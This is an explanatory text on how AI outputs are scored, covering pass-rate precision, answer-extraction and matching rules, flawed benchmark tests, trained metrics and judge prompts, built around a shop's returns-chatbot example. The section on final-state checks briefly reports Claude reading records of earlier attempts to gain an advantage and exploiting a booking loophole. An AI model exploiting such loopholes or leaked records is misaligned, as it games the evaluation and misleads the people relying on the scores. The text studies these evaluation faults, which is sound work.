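Keeping a test private doesn't help when scores approach the ceiling. On the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder coding test, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Near the top, large improvements produce small changes in the score. If the returns chatbot passes 98% of 200 questions, it fails four, and a new version that makes half as many mistakes gains only one percentage point. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues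 (2026) checked whether 60 public and private tests could still separate the five best models on each. They rated 29 as highly or very highly saturated. Older and smaller tests were generally more saturated. The four private tests were about as saturated as the public ones, though four is a very small sample.

The count of 29 is also less reliable than it looks. To keep a few very large tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues treated a test of *n* items as if it had only √*n*, so 10,000 items counted as 100. This makes models harder to tell apart. When they used the actual number of items, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, although the order of the tests changed little.

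A saturated test can no longer measure progress, but it can still be used to detect when a system gets worse. Anthropic's engineers move tasks that a system nearly always passes into a regression suite, which they rerun after each change. If the pass rate falls from 99% to 93%, they know the change may have broken something.

A test set can also go out of date. If the shop extends its return period to 60 days, its reference answers about returns will be wrong and the scorer will fail correct replies. If it starts selling gift cards, the old questions won't cover them. Sigler and Xue recommend treating the set as a "living collection" and adding to it from the records of real use. That conflicts with keeping it fixed, and a practical compromise is to release numbered versions, perhaps a few times a year, instead of changing the set a little every week.

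### How precise is a pass rate?

A test set is a sample of the questions customers might ask, and another sample would give a slightly different pass rate. For *n* independent items and a pass rate *p*, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*).

With 200 items and a pass rate of 80%, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.16 / 200) = 0.055, or about 5.5 points either way. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of items, so halving it to 2.8 points takes four times as many items, or 800. With 50 items, the margin is 11 points. Anthropic's engineers defend their small starting sets on the ground that early changes to a system have large effects. That is fair, but if a team keeps the same 50 tasks for a mature product, most of the score changes it sees will be noise.

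The formula fails when the pass rate is close to 100%. If a chatbot passes all 50 questions, the formula gives a margin of zero, yet a chatbot that fails 6% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites a finding that such intervals are unreliable for tests of a few hundred items or fewer, and advice to allow for questions that come in groups. Suppose the 200 questions include five from each of 40 customers, and the results for two questions from the same customer have a correlation of 0.3. The set is then equivalent to 200 / (1 + 4 × 0.3) = 91 independent questions, by the same calculation that reduced Kohli's nine judges to two votes. The margin grows to 8.2 points.

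Anthropic's developer documentation recommends many automatically graded questions over a few hand-graded ones. Using more questions reduces sampling error, but not the automated scorer's own errors.

### Comparing two systems on the same items

Often the shop only needs to know whether the new version is better than the old one. Suppose the old version passes 80% and the new one 85%, each on its own set of 200 questions. The margin of error on the difference is 7.4 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be luck, for example because the new version got easier questions.

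If both versions answer the same 200 questions, the shop can ignore every question on which they get the same result. Suppose the new version fixes 14 failures and breaks 4 replies that used to pass. That is again a gain of 5 points, but its margin is now

1.96 × √(14 + 4 − (14 − 4)² / 200) / 200 = 0.041,

or 4.1 points, so the improvement is probably real. The benefit depends on how similar the versions are. If the new one had fixed 30 replies and broken 20, the gain would still be 5 points but the margin would be 6.9.

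Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, examined 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard and found that comparing them on shared questions took a median of 2.15 times fewer items than the formula for separate questions requires. Even so, 11 of the 40 comparisons had too few items to reliably detect a gap of the size shown, which Kotawala defines as detecting it four times out of five. The models in those pairs may still differ, but the leaderboard was too small to rank them.

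Language models also give different answers to the same question from one run to the next, and averaging several runs removes much of this variation. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calculates the effect on HumanEval for models that solve half of its 164 problems. If two such models answer separate questions, their scores must differ by 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant. Using the same questions for both lowers the threshold to 8 points, and also averaging their answers over several runs lowers it to 2 to 4. Few teams could pay people to label five answers to each question, so in practice this extra precision is a benefit of automated scoring.

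### When the scorer pays for itself

Suppose that building and checking a scorer costs $1,600, each run has 500 outputs, a human label costs $2 and an automated one costs $0.01. These prices are invented, but the method works with any others. People cost $1,000 per run and the scorer costs $5, so it saves $995 each time. It breaks even after

1,600 / (500 × (2 − 0.01)) = 1.6 runs,

which means that it pays for itself on the second run. The last column below shows what happens if the shop changes its criterion after that run and has to build and check the scorer again at full price.

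| Runs so far | Human labels | Scorer, same criterion | Scorer, criterion changed after run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,605 | $1,605 |
| 2 | $2,000 | $1,610 | $1,610 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $1,615 | $3,215 |
| 4 | $4,000 | $1,620 | $3,220 |

The break-even point depends on the size of each run. With 200 outputs, the scorer saves $398 per run and pays for itself only on the fifth. If a team would otherwise have people label only perhaps 100 outputs, for $200, the scorer takes nine runs to recover its cost, although scoring 500 outputs gives it a sampling margin of 3.5 points instead of 7.8. Upkeep makes less difference. If people check 50 of the 500 labels on each run, for $100, the scorer still pays for itself on the second run.

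If the criterion changes, the calculation of whether reuse pays has to start over, because the $1,600 paid for a scorer built for the old criterion. The questions can usually be reused, and so may much of the code or prompt, so a small change to the rubric might cost far less than the first build. But the shop still needs new human labels to check the scorer against the new criterion. If it has kept its old outputs, it can rescore five earlier runs under the new criterion for $25, while having people relabel them would cost $5,000.

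If the criterion changes after every run and each rebuild costs the full price, the scorer costs $1,605 per run, while human labelling costs $1,000. Shankar and colleagues found that reviewers often revise their criteria when they first read outputs, so a team whose criteria are still changing is better off labelling by hand until its rubric has lasted for a run or two.

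## How do code-based scorers work, and where do they go wrong?

A human reviewer can decide whether an answer is acceptable while reading it, but whoever writes a code-based scorer has to decide beforehand, and the program then applies that decision to every output. When the shop's developer chose to search replies for "30 days", they were judging in advance what correct replies would look like. Code-based scorers mostly go wrong on answers their authors did not foresee.

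### Extracting the final answer

A language model usually writes several lines of working before it answers a maths problem. The scorer first has to find the answer, typically with a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes which characters to look for. Whoever writes the pattern has to guess where the answer will appear and how the model will introduce it.

*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) measured how much the rule for extracting an answer affects the score. It applied three rules to the same set of replies from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Taking the last number in each reply gave an accuracy of 90.37%, taking only a number that followed the marker "####" gave 87.87%, and searching for certain phrases and equals signs gave 54.59%. Because the replies were the same, these differences of up to 36 points came entirely from the scorer.

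The rule that produces the highest score isn't necessarily the most accurate. If a reply stops halfway at "that leaves 7 apples" and the reference answer happens to be 7, a rule that takes the last number as the answer marks the reply correct. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) avoids this rule for that reason when scoring MATH, a set of competition problems. Its scorer takes the last boxed expression, or looks for the words "the final answer is" if there is no box.

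Extraction can also fail much more often for one group of outputs than for another, which distorts comparisons. In *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), the first extraction rule found no answer in 97.99% of the Korean replies from Gemma-3-4B-It, a small Google model, but in only 13.33% of its English ones. After the researchers improved the Korean rule, the failure rate was below 15% for every model, so most of the Gemma replies that had failed did contain an answer. The researchers read 160 of the remaining failures and found no valid final answer in any of them.

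The paper counted extraction failures as wrong answers, partly because following a format instruction is a skill. That makes sense if another program will read the output, since an answer in the wrong place is then useless. It makes less sense if the scorer is meant to measure knowledge of the subject. Reporting "no answer found" separately from "wrong answer" lets readers decide whether to count extraction failures as errors.

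*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect on a larger scale, with 36 models and 15 tasks. The researchers asked each model to end with "Final answer:", extracted what followed, and compared the scores with labels from a separate language model, which agreed with 3,212 human annotations 97.5% of the time. On maths problems, the code scored Llama-3 70B, a large model from Meta, 30.4 points too low, and 29.0 of those points came from failed extraction. On multiple-choice questions, Qwen-3 32B dropped about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models. The researchers were proposing a trained scorer as the alternative, so they had a reason to look for cases like these.

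Well-made extraction rules can be accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) checked 200 random replies by hand and found that its rules had extracted the answer correctly from 98.5% of them. The rules tried several patterns in turn, and the questions were either multiple-choice or had numerical answers.

### Normalising and comparing

Once it has an answer, the scorer usually *normalises* it, which means removing differences that don't matter. *EffGen* (2026) gives typical rules for short answers: convert to lower case, delete punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and remove extra spaces. "The Eiffel Tower." becomes "eiffel tower". The scorer then applies *exact match*, which passes an answer only if it is identical to the reference.

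Every normalisation rule assumes that some difference between answers doesn't matter, and whether that is true depends on the task. Ignoring capitals is harmless for city names, but in chemistry it makes cobalt (Co) match carbon monoxide (CO). Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, advises settling these rules before looking at a model's mistakes. A team that adds rules afterwards will tend to choose ones that excuse its own model's errors.

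If exact match fails, *EffGen* accepts short answers that are at most two single-character edits away from the reference. This allows for a misspelled name, but it would also accept "1918" for "1914". The shop couldn't use this rule because it would accept "60 days" for "30 days", which differ by one edit.

Numbers need a tolerance, which can be absolute or relative. For an answer *a*, a reference *r* and a tolerance ε, the two rules are

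|*a* − *r*| ≤ ε (absolute) and |*a* − *r*| ≤ ε·|*r*| (relative).

Setting the tolerance ε requires judging how large an error a reasonable reader would accept. In CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce published research results, Anthropic's engineers found an overly strict grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". The benchmark also had ambiguous tasks and some that nobody could reproduce exactly. After the engineers fixed these faults and gave the model a less restrictive setup, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

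A checker can also accept wrong answers. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested one with a relative tolerance of 0.0001. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one from there up, because the allowed error grows with the reference and reaches 1 at 10,000. For example, it rejects 1,001 when the reference is 1,000 but accepts 10,001 when the reference is 10,000. That might be fine for a measurement in metres, but not for a problem about counting.

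For formulas, the scorer can test *symbolic equivalence*. It subtracts the model's answer from the reference answer and passes it if the difference simplifies to zero. This correctly treats (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 as equal. But the test accepts any equivalent form, which isn't always right. If the question was to factorise *x*² + 2*x* + 1, a model could pass by returning the expression unchanged.

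### How many correct answers do the checkers reject?

Maths checkers often reject correct answers, though they rarely accept wrong ones. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular checkers on a strong open model's answers to questions from four datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its labels agreed with human judgements on 1,000 examples at a kappa of 0.93. More than 99% of the answers that the checkers passed were correct, but the checkers passed an average of only 86% of the correct answers, and 78% on a harder dataset. At the average rate, and with no wrong answers accepted, a model that answers 80% of questions correctly would score 69%.

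Huang and colleagues also found that sensitivity was lower for stronger models. They attribute this to difficult questions that only strong models solve and whose answers are harder to match. Such errors make a checker understate the difference between strong and weak models.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that another checker had rejected in *TinyV*. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of them were correct, and the researchers reviewed 200 of those by hand and found that 199 were. The abstract wrongly presents the 38.5% as a share of all the model's responses instead of the rejected ones. The model had answered more than 250,000 problems four times each, so the checker rejected roughly one in ten correct answers, which fits the results of Huang and colleagues. The most common cause was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and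 notation, such as an interval in one and an inequality in the other.

Xin measured false rejects without human labels by using a program to rewrite 4,990 reference answers in ways that can't change their meaning. A checker that rejects a rewritten answer has therefore made a mistake. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers, and two settings of the same software library, Math-Verify, disagreed on almost half. Under the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and even a full stop after the answer could cause a rejection. Real models make such formatting changes less often than the program did, so these percentages don't estimate how many points a model loses.

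Real answers trigger similar errors. *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (2026) reports that Math-Verify rejected a model's answer of one quarter when the correct answer was one quarter, because the model had used a typesetting command that prints the fraction slightly larger. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) scored the same answers to MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, under three matching rules. Compared with the standard rule, the lenient rule raised scores by 2.7 to 6.7 points and strict string comparison lowered them by 5.3 to 8.6, so the choice of rule could move a score by 8 to 15 points.

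Physics answers seem to be harder still to match. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers review questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had received a failing score. In three tests built from existing exercises, the reviewers traced 148 of 152 cases to a bad question, a wrong reference answer or a scoring error, and the other four to the model. One question asked for the tension in a rope. The model answered *P*/(3√6) and the reference was (√6/18)*P*. The two are equal, but the scorer gave no credit. It counts the edits needed to turn one formula's structure into the other's, so it penalises a correct answer written in a different form.

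The reviewers looked only at apparent failures, so the 148 cases don't give the scorers' overall error rate. But on PHYBench, the test with the rope question, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 26.5% to 90.2% after the researchers removed 13 of the 100 questions, changed the instructions to the model, and replaced the code-based scorer with a judge model. Even if the model had always failed those 13 questions, removing them would have raised its score only to about 30%, so most of the increase must have come from the new instructions and scorer.

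### Structured data and rule checks

Suppose the shop's chatbot also turns each return request into a record with an order number, an item and a reason. These records are usually written in JSON, a text format made of named fields. A string comparison would fail a correct record that lists its fields in a different order, so the scorer should read both records and compare them field by field. Someone still has to decide which fields matter, whether the text "3" equals the number 3, and whether one wrong field fails the whole record. An order number should match exactly, but the wording of a reason can reasonably vary.

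A scorer may also fail on a correct output because it has no rule for the output's structure. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a contract-review system whose new instructions asked for a list of findings instead of a single record. The model complied and classified the findings correctly, but the scoring program crashed on the list, so a working version could get a 0% pass rate. Xin recommends reporting the share of outputs on which the scorer reached any verdict. One of the four maths checkers reached no verdict on 12.7% of its inputs, which is a different fault from rejecting them.

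Wahi's system also had to quote the offending passage from each contract. The quotation passed if at least half of all the distinct words in it and the reviewer's passage combined appeared in both. If the reviewer marked a passage with 40 distinct words and the system quoted only the 18 that mattered, the overlap was 18/40 = 0.45 and the quotation failed. Human readers accepted such shortened quotations as correct.

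Some checks need no reference answer. *EffGen* includes the problem of placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. This problem has many solutions, and a program can check any arrangement directly instead of comparing it with an answer key. Length and format checks don't need a reference answer either, and they are completely valid when the rule is the criterion. For example, a 101-word reply fails by definition if the shop's website displays only 100 words. But if the shop uses the same limit to judge whether a reply is concise, 99 words of padding will pass.

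### Word overlap

When many wordings are acceptable, a scorer can count how many words an answer shares with the reference. The most common versions are BLEU, ROUGE and token F1. According to Evidently AI's *LLM evaluation metrics and methods, explained simply*, BLEU emphasises *precision*, the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference, and ROUGE emphasises *recall*, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. *Token F1* combines precision *P* and recall *R*:

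F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Say the shop's reference answer is "returns accepted within 30 days", which has five words. A chatbot replies, correctly, "you have 30 days to send it back". Only "30" and "days" match, so precision is 2/8, recall is 2/5, and F1 is 0.31. A second chatbot replies, wrongly, "returns not accepted within 30 days". This reply contains all five reference words, so precision is 5/6, recall is 1, and F1 is 0.91.

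| | "you have 30 days to send it back" (correct) | "returns not accepted within 30 days" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Token F1** | 0.31 | 0.91 |
| **ROUGE-L recall** | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| **BLEU** | 0 | 0.54 |

ROUGE-L counts the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, and here it gives the wrong answer a perfect score. BLEU also counts matching sequences of two, three and four words. The correct answer has no matching three-word sequence, so its BLEU score is zero. No cut-off on any of these measures would pass the correct answer and fail the wrong one.

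Scoring by word overlap relies on the assumptions that a good answer will use the same words as the reference and that every word matters about equally. The word "not" reverses the meaning but is only one word in six. Adding more references helps only with the first assumption. If the shop adds "you have 30 days to send items back" and takes the better of the two matches, the correct answer's F1 rises to 0.88, still below the wrong answer's 0.91.

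Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole collections of answers, not single ones, but averaging over a collection does not remove the error that arises when one system consistently writes longer answers. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used ROUGE-L to score answers to questions about a given passage, Gemma-3 27B scored 28.7 points too low because its answers were wordier than the references, even though it almost always put them in the requested place.

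The obvious fix for the wrong answer is to reject any reply that contains a negation. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports a test of stricter versions of a scorer that searches answers to biology questions for the expected label. These versions rejected negations, alternatives such as "this or that", or answers of more than 15 words. None of them changed any scores on the models' real answers, so a weakness that is easy to demonstrate with an invented example may have no effect on real scores. For the shop, a ban on negations would wrongly fail "You can return items within 30 days, but not sale items".

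### Unit tests

Unit tests avoid the problem of different wordings, but their author has to choose a set of inputs and the correct result for each. A solution that fails only on other inputs will pass.

In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) surveyed 58 studies of automated scorers used in training and found that unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, while answer checkers mostly err by rejecting right answers. In one study, increasing the number of HumanEval tests 80-fold lowered models' scores by up to 28.9%. In another, an automated attacker found incorrect solutions that passed the tests for 28.5% of sampled SWE-bench Verified tasks. Ordinary attempts would get past the tests less often than a determined attacker. Extra tests can also be wrong. When researchers inspected programs that had passed a small set of tests and failed a larger one, only about half were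 faulty.

Tests can also reject correct programs. SWE-bench Verified takes its tests from the projects' own records, where a developer wrote them to check one particular repair. In early 2026 OpenAI examined 138 of its 500 tasks, the ones that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and a further team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks:

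- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests imported a function named "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentioned. A working solution that used another name failed immediately.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a repair that had fixed three.
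- The other 5.1% had various problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3. Those 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the whole benchmark, and the total share is higher if any of the 362 tasks that OpenAI didn't examine are also flawed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed.

OpenAI later audited SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark it had recommended as a replacement, found faults of both kinds, and withdrew its recommendation. Five engineers reviewed each task flagged by an automated screening, and they judged 249 of the 731 public tasks (34.1%) to be broken. In a parallel review, AI agents investigated and a researcher made the final decision, which led to 27.4% being judged broken. The two reviews differed most on tests that check too little and so let incomplete solutions pass. Engineers chose this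 as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

A project may not want a solution even if it passes good tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the judgement of maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, recruited four maintainers to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 tasks from three SWE-bench Verified projects. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

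The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had accepted years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the models' test pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have entered the project.

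Only some of the maintainers' rejections reveal scoring errors. Maintainers rejected some patches because they failed to fix the reported problem or broke other code. Those are false accepts, because the tests are meant to catch such failures. They rejected others for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions, which the tests were not designed to measure. METR also points out that the models had a single attempt, whereas human developers revise their work after feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may be different for current models.

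METR's and OpenAI's findings on how often SWE-bench Verified rejects good work differ widely, but they aren't directly comparable. METR's maintainers looked at failed patches for 27 tasks and found valid ones for only one task, or 3.7%, though a sample this small is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. OpenAI found faults in most of the tasks it examined, but it deliberately chose tasks that a strong model kept failing, where bad tests are most likely. Its engineers also asked whether the tests *could* reject a valid solution, not whether they had rejected one.

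The two studies used the same benchmark, but OpenAI examined tasks that a model failed and mostly found reasons to raise the score, while METR examined patches that passed and found reasons to lower it. Subtracting one figure from the other would not give a corrected pass rate, because the samples differ and the maintainers judged patches on more than the tests check.

### Checks of the final state

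A program can confirm that a shop's chatbot has refunded an order by checking the database for a refund of the right amount on the right order. Anthropic's engineers describe two benchmarks that make similar checks on agents that operate a computer. WebArena checks that an order exists, not just that a confirmation page appeared, and OSWorld inspects files, settings and databases after each task.

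The designer has to decide which final states count as success. A check that looks only for the refund will miss a second refund on the same order. Comparing the whole database with one expected state will catch the second refund, but it will also reject any acceptable result the designer didn't think of. The starting state also matters, because a refund left over from an earlier run would let a chatbot pass without doing anything. Anthropic's engineers saw a related problem when Claude gained an advantage on some tasks by reading records of previous attempts.

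They also advise against requiring an agent to take particular steps in a particular order, because agents often find valid routes that nobody planned for. Checking only the result avoids that problem, but results can be unexpected too. In the benchmark τ²-bench, one model plays the customer and the model under test plays the airline's agent. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a booking task there after using a loophole to the customer's benefit.

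Whether the failure was a false reject depends on whose label the score is supposed to predict. A customer would pass the agent, but the airline might fail it for exploiting a mistake in the rules, and then correct them. The test's designers had never considered this case, but their program will mark it as a failure every time. A human reviewer could have noticed that the case was unusual and asked someone.

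A badly chosen success condition can reward the wrong behaviour. According to Anthropic's engineers, the instructions for some tasks in a METR benchmark were to reach a stated score, but the grader required a higher one. Models that followed the instructions failed, and did worse than models that ignored the stated goal.

### Repeatable is not the same as valid

Code-based scorers are cheap to run, and they give the same output the same score every time, so a change in the score must come from a change in the outputs. When a score looks wrong, a developer can correct the rule responsible and rescore every stored output within minutes. OpenAI's engineers, for example, could identify the exact line that rejected valid solutions.

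Code can also agree closely with people, even on complicated outputs. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes programs that check the results of 46 families of scientific software. Two annotators judged 184 outputs without seeing the programs' verdicts, then settled their differences. The programs agreed with their final judgments on 98.37% of the outputs. The wrong outputs included deliberate faults such as incorrect units, so natural mistakes might be harder to catch. In the full audit, the programs rejected six correct outputs, all because the same surface can be built from different meshes of small polygons. These results fit Raschka's rule that code is the right scorer when correct answers have a standard form or a computer can check them.

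A code-based scorer can give the same verdicts every time and still be wrong. Each of the three extraction rules for Qwen3-8B would produce the same score if rerun, but those scores are 90.37%, 87.87% and 54.59%, and at most one can be the true pass rate. Rerunning a code-based scorer therefore provides no new information, whereas rerunning a judge model at least shows when its verdict is unstable.

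People have to read some of the outputs to find these errors, including some that passed. Developers naturally investigate failures, which is how Ansari and colleagues found their false rejects, but false accepts are among the passes. If the shop's developer reads only the replies that failed the string check, they will soon find "thirty days", but they will never see "Returns not accepted within 30 days", which passed because it contains the right string.

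## How do model-based scorers work?

A string check for "30 days" rejects "thirty days", but a model-based scorer can accept both because it has learned from large amounts of text that they mean the same thing. What else it accepts depends on how it was trained or instructed. Some scorers learn mainly from ordinary text and others from thousands of human ratings, while a judge model relies mostly on written instructions.

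### Embedding similarity

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, kept the idea of comparing an answer with a reference but let similar words count as partial matches. BERTScore first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model, such as Google's BERT, turns each token into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. The scorer then computes the *cosine similarity* between every token in the answer and every token in the reference, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. For recall, each reference token keeps only its best match in the answer, and the scorer averages these:

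recall = (1/*n*) × Σᵢ maxⱼ sim(*r*ᵢ, *a*ⱼ),

where *r*ᵢ are the *n* reference tokens and *a*ⱼ the answer tokens. Precision runs the same calculation from the answer's side, and F1 combines the two as before. Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU prefers "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", because the first shares more words with the reference. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign".

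It helps less with the shop's two problem answers. The reference was "returns accepted within 30 days". Suppose, for illustration, that the best matches in the correct reply, "you have 30 days to send it back", are 0.7 for "returns", 0.5 for "accepted", 0.5 for "within" and 0.9 each for "30" and "days". Recall is then 0.70, well above the 0.40 from matching whole words. But the wrong reply, "returns not accepted within 30 days", contains all five reference words. Even if "not" lowers the match for "accepted" to 0.85 and the other four score 0.95, recall is 0.93, so the wrong reply again scores higher. Zhang and colleagues also offer a version that gives rare words more weight, but that would probably make this case worse because "not" is very common.

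BERT learned by predicting hidden words in human-written text, and BERTScore uses it without further training on human ratings. Zhang and colleagues used rated translations only to choose which of BERT's internal layers to take the numbers from, so a team can apply BERTScore without collecting its own labels. But BERT wasn't trained to recognize which differences matter to a customer, so BERTScore may give a high score to a sentence that matches the reference except for a wrong number of days.

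Raw scores also tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues compute the average score, *b*, of a million random sentence pairs and rescale each score to (score − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 becomes 0.5. Rescaling keeps the answers in the same order, but a score of 0.5 still doesn't mean that half of reviewers would pass the answer.

BERTScore could improve little on BLEU for ranking whole translation systems, because BLEU's rankings already correlated closely with human ratings for most languages. On translations into English from six languages, the correlation was between 0.970 and 0.986 for BLEU and between 0.988 and 0.999 for BERTScore's F1. For the seventh language, Turkish, BERTScore's correlation was only 0.50, compared with 0.66 for BLEU, but with only five systems to rank, a single misplaced system can cause a drop of that size.

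### Metrics trained on human ratings

In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020) trained a translation scorer to predict human ratings. COMET takes the source text, the machine's translation and a human reference, and turns each into a list of numbers. It multiplies the translation's list by each of the other two, number by number, and also takes the differences. A small network converts the results into a score, and training adjusts the whole model until its scores are close to the human ones.

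Rei and colleagues trained three versions of their metric on three kinds of human judgement. The first predicts how much editing a translation needs, and learned from 173,000 translations that people had corrected. The second learned which of two translations people had rated higher. The third learned from 12,000 translated customer-support messages in which trained annotators had marked errors. A minor error counted as 1 point, a major one as 5 and a critical one as 10, adjusted for length. A single wrong word can be a critical error but need almost no editing, so the first version could score such a translation well and the third badly. Anyone who uses a trained metric therefore needs to know which kind of judgement it was trained on.

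The gain was clearest on single sentences. Rei and colleagues report a rank correlation, which converts directly into the share of pairs of translations that a metric orders correctly. For English to German, that share was 62% for BLEU, 68% for BERTScore and 71% for the best COMET version. The test excluded pairs whose human scores differed by 25 points or less out of 100, so even the best version misordered almost three in ten pairs with a clear difference in human scores. Some of those errors probably reflect careless human ratings.

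Developers can also train a scorer without the reference. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) describes this version, which predicts the human score from only the source and translation, so it can score live traffic.

Trained metrics are less reliable on texts that differ from their training data. *VakyArth* (2026) tested three of them on 416 translations involving colloquial language from India. A 2022 version of COMET had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores, compared with about 0.79 for two newer metrics, XCOMET and MetricX. The researchers suspect that the newer two were fitted too closely to formal text. All three matched human scores best on large, obvious errors and did worse when a translation got the words right but missed what the speaker was implying. The study had only one rater per language, so some of the gap could reflect those raters' preferences.

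Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) compared 48 scorers on 16 language pairs in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, the report of a yearly competition. Scorers built on large language models were best at ranking whole translation systems. On single segments, BERTScore, chrF and one other reference-based measure outperformed both the language models and the trained metrics, even though chrF only counts shared runs of letters. The organisers call this surprising and can't fully explain it. The result suggests that the best scorer for choosing between two versions of a chatbot may not be the best for catching individual bad replies. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report on translation models, cites the next year's findings, whose title describes compact open models as "competitive quality evaluators".

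### Classifiers

A classifier sorts texts into fixed categories. To build one for toxicity, developers collect comments, ask people to mark each as toxic or not, and train a model to predict the mark. The model then estimates the probability that a new text is toxic, and the developers choose a cut-off. Blocking every reply that scores above 0.5 catches more toxic replies than blocking only those above 0.9, but it also blocks more harmless ones.

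A classifier trained on human-rated comments learns what the raters objected to in those comments, which were often rated without the surrounding conversation. "That's what everyone says" is harmless in most chats but insulting after a customer says that someone stole their parcel. A classifier that receives only the reply gives it the same score in both cases.

Some classifiers take two texts and predict whether one supports the other. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, used one called HallOumi to check whether the web pages cited in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above the search results, supported the statements that cited them. HallOumi processed each page in overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens. A sentence counted as supported if HallOumi gave it a probability of at least 0.5 of being supported by any one window, and a statement passed if at least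 half of its factual sentences were supported.

Two people checked 100 of the statements. HallOumi passed 51 of the 67 that they judged supported (76% sensitivity) and rejected 30 of the 33 that they judged unsupported (91% specificity). Most of its errors were false rejects, so its raw figure of 47% supported was probably too low. The windows may be partly responsible, because no single window supports a sentence that combines a dose given at the top of a page with the age it applies to, given at the bottom.

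### What goes into a judge prompt

All of the scorers so far have their criterion built in. With a judge model, the team writes the criterion down in ordinary language and can change it in a minute. A survey by You, Cai and colleagues (2026), *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, defines the basic form as

*ŷ* = *J*(*x*, *C*),

where *x* is the output to score, *C* is everything else in the prompt, and *ŷ* is the verdict. The judge has only *x*, *C* and whatever it learned in training to go on.

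For the returns chatbot, a prompt that grades one reply for correctness might be:

> You are checking replies from a shop's support chatbot. Judge factual correctness only. Ignore tone and length.
>
> Shop policy: Customers can return items within 30 days of delivery. Sale items cannot be returned. Customers pay the return postage.
>
> Customer's question: {question}
>
> Chatbot's reply: {reply}
>
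> Fail the reply if anything in it contradicts the policy, or if it promises something the policy does not offer. Pass a reply that leaves out the exception for sale items.
>
> First quote the words that decide the matter and explain your decision in one sentence. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNSURE on a new line.

A program inserts the question and reply into the prompt, sends it to the judge model, and reads the verdict from the last line of the response. If the reply is "You can return items within 30 days, and we pay the postage", the judge should quote the second half, which contradicts the shop's policy, and fail the reply. Without the policy in the prompt, the judge would have to guess whether the shop pays the postage, since many shops do. A person at the shop can then read the replies marked UNSURE.

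The explanation comes before the verdict so that it can influence the verdict. A language model writes one token at a time, and each token can be influenced only by the text before it.

Teams often add a few graded examples to the scorer's prompt. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 three examples, it became more consistent on pairs of similar answers, choosing the same answer in both orders 77.5% of the time instead of 65%. But the longer prompts cost four times as much, and they left the examples out of their main experiments because greater consistency doesn't necessarily make a judge more accurate.

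### Four forms of judging

Small changes to the prompt produce the other common forms.

| Form | What the judge receives | What it returns | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Single output** | A question and one reply | A verdict or score | Tracking a pass rate, including on live traffic |
| **Pairwise** | A question and two replies | The better reply, or a tie | Choosing between two versions |
| **Against a reference** | A question, one reply and a stored answer | Whether the two agree | Questions with a known answer |
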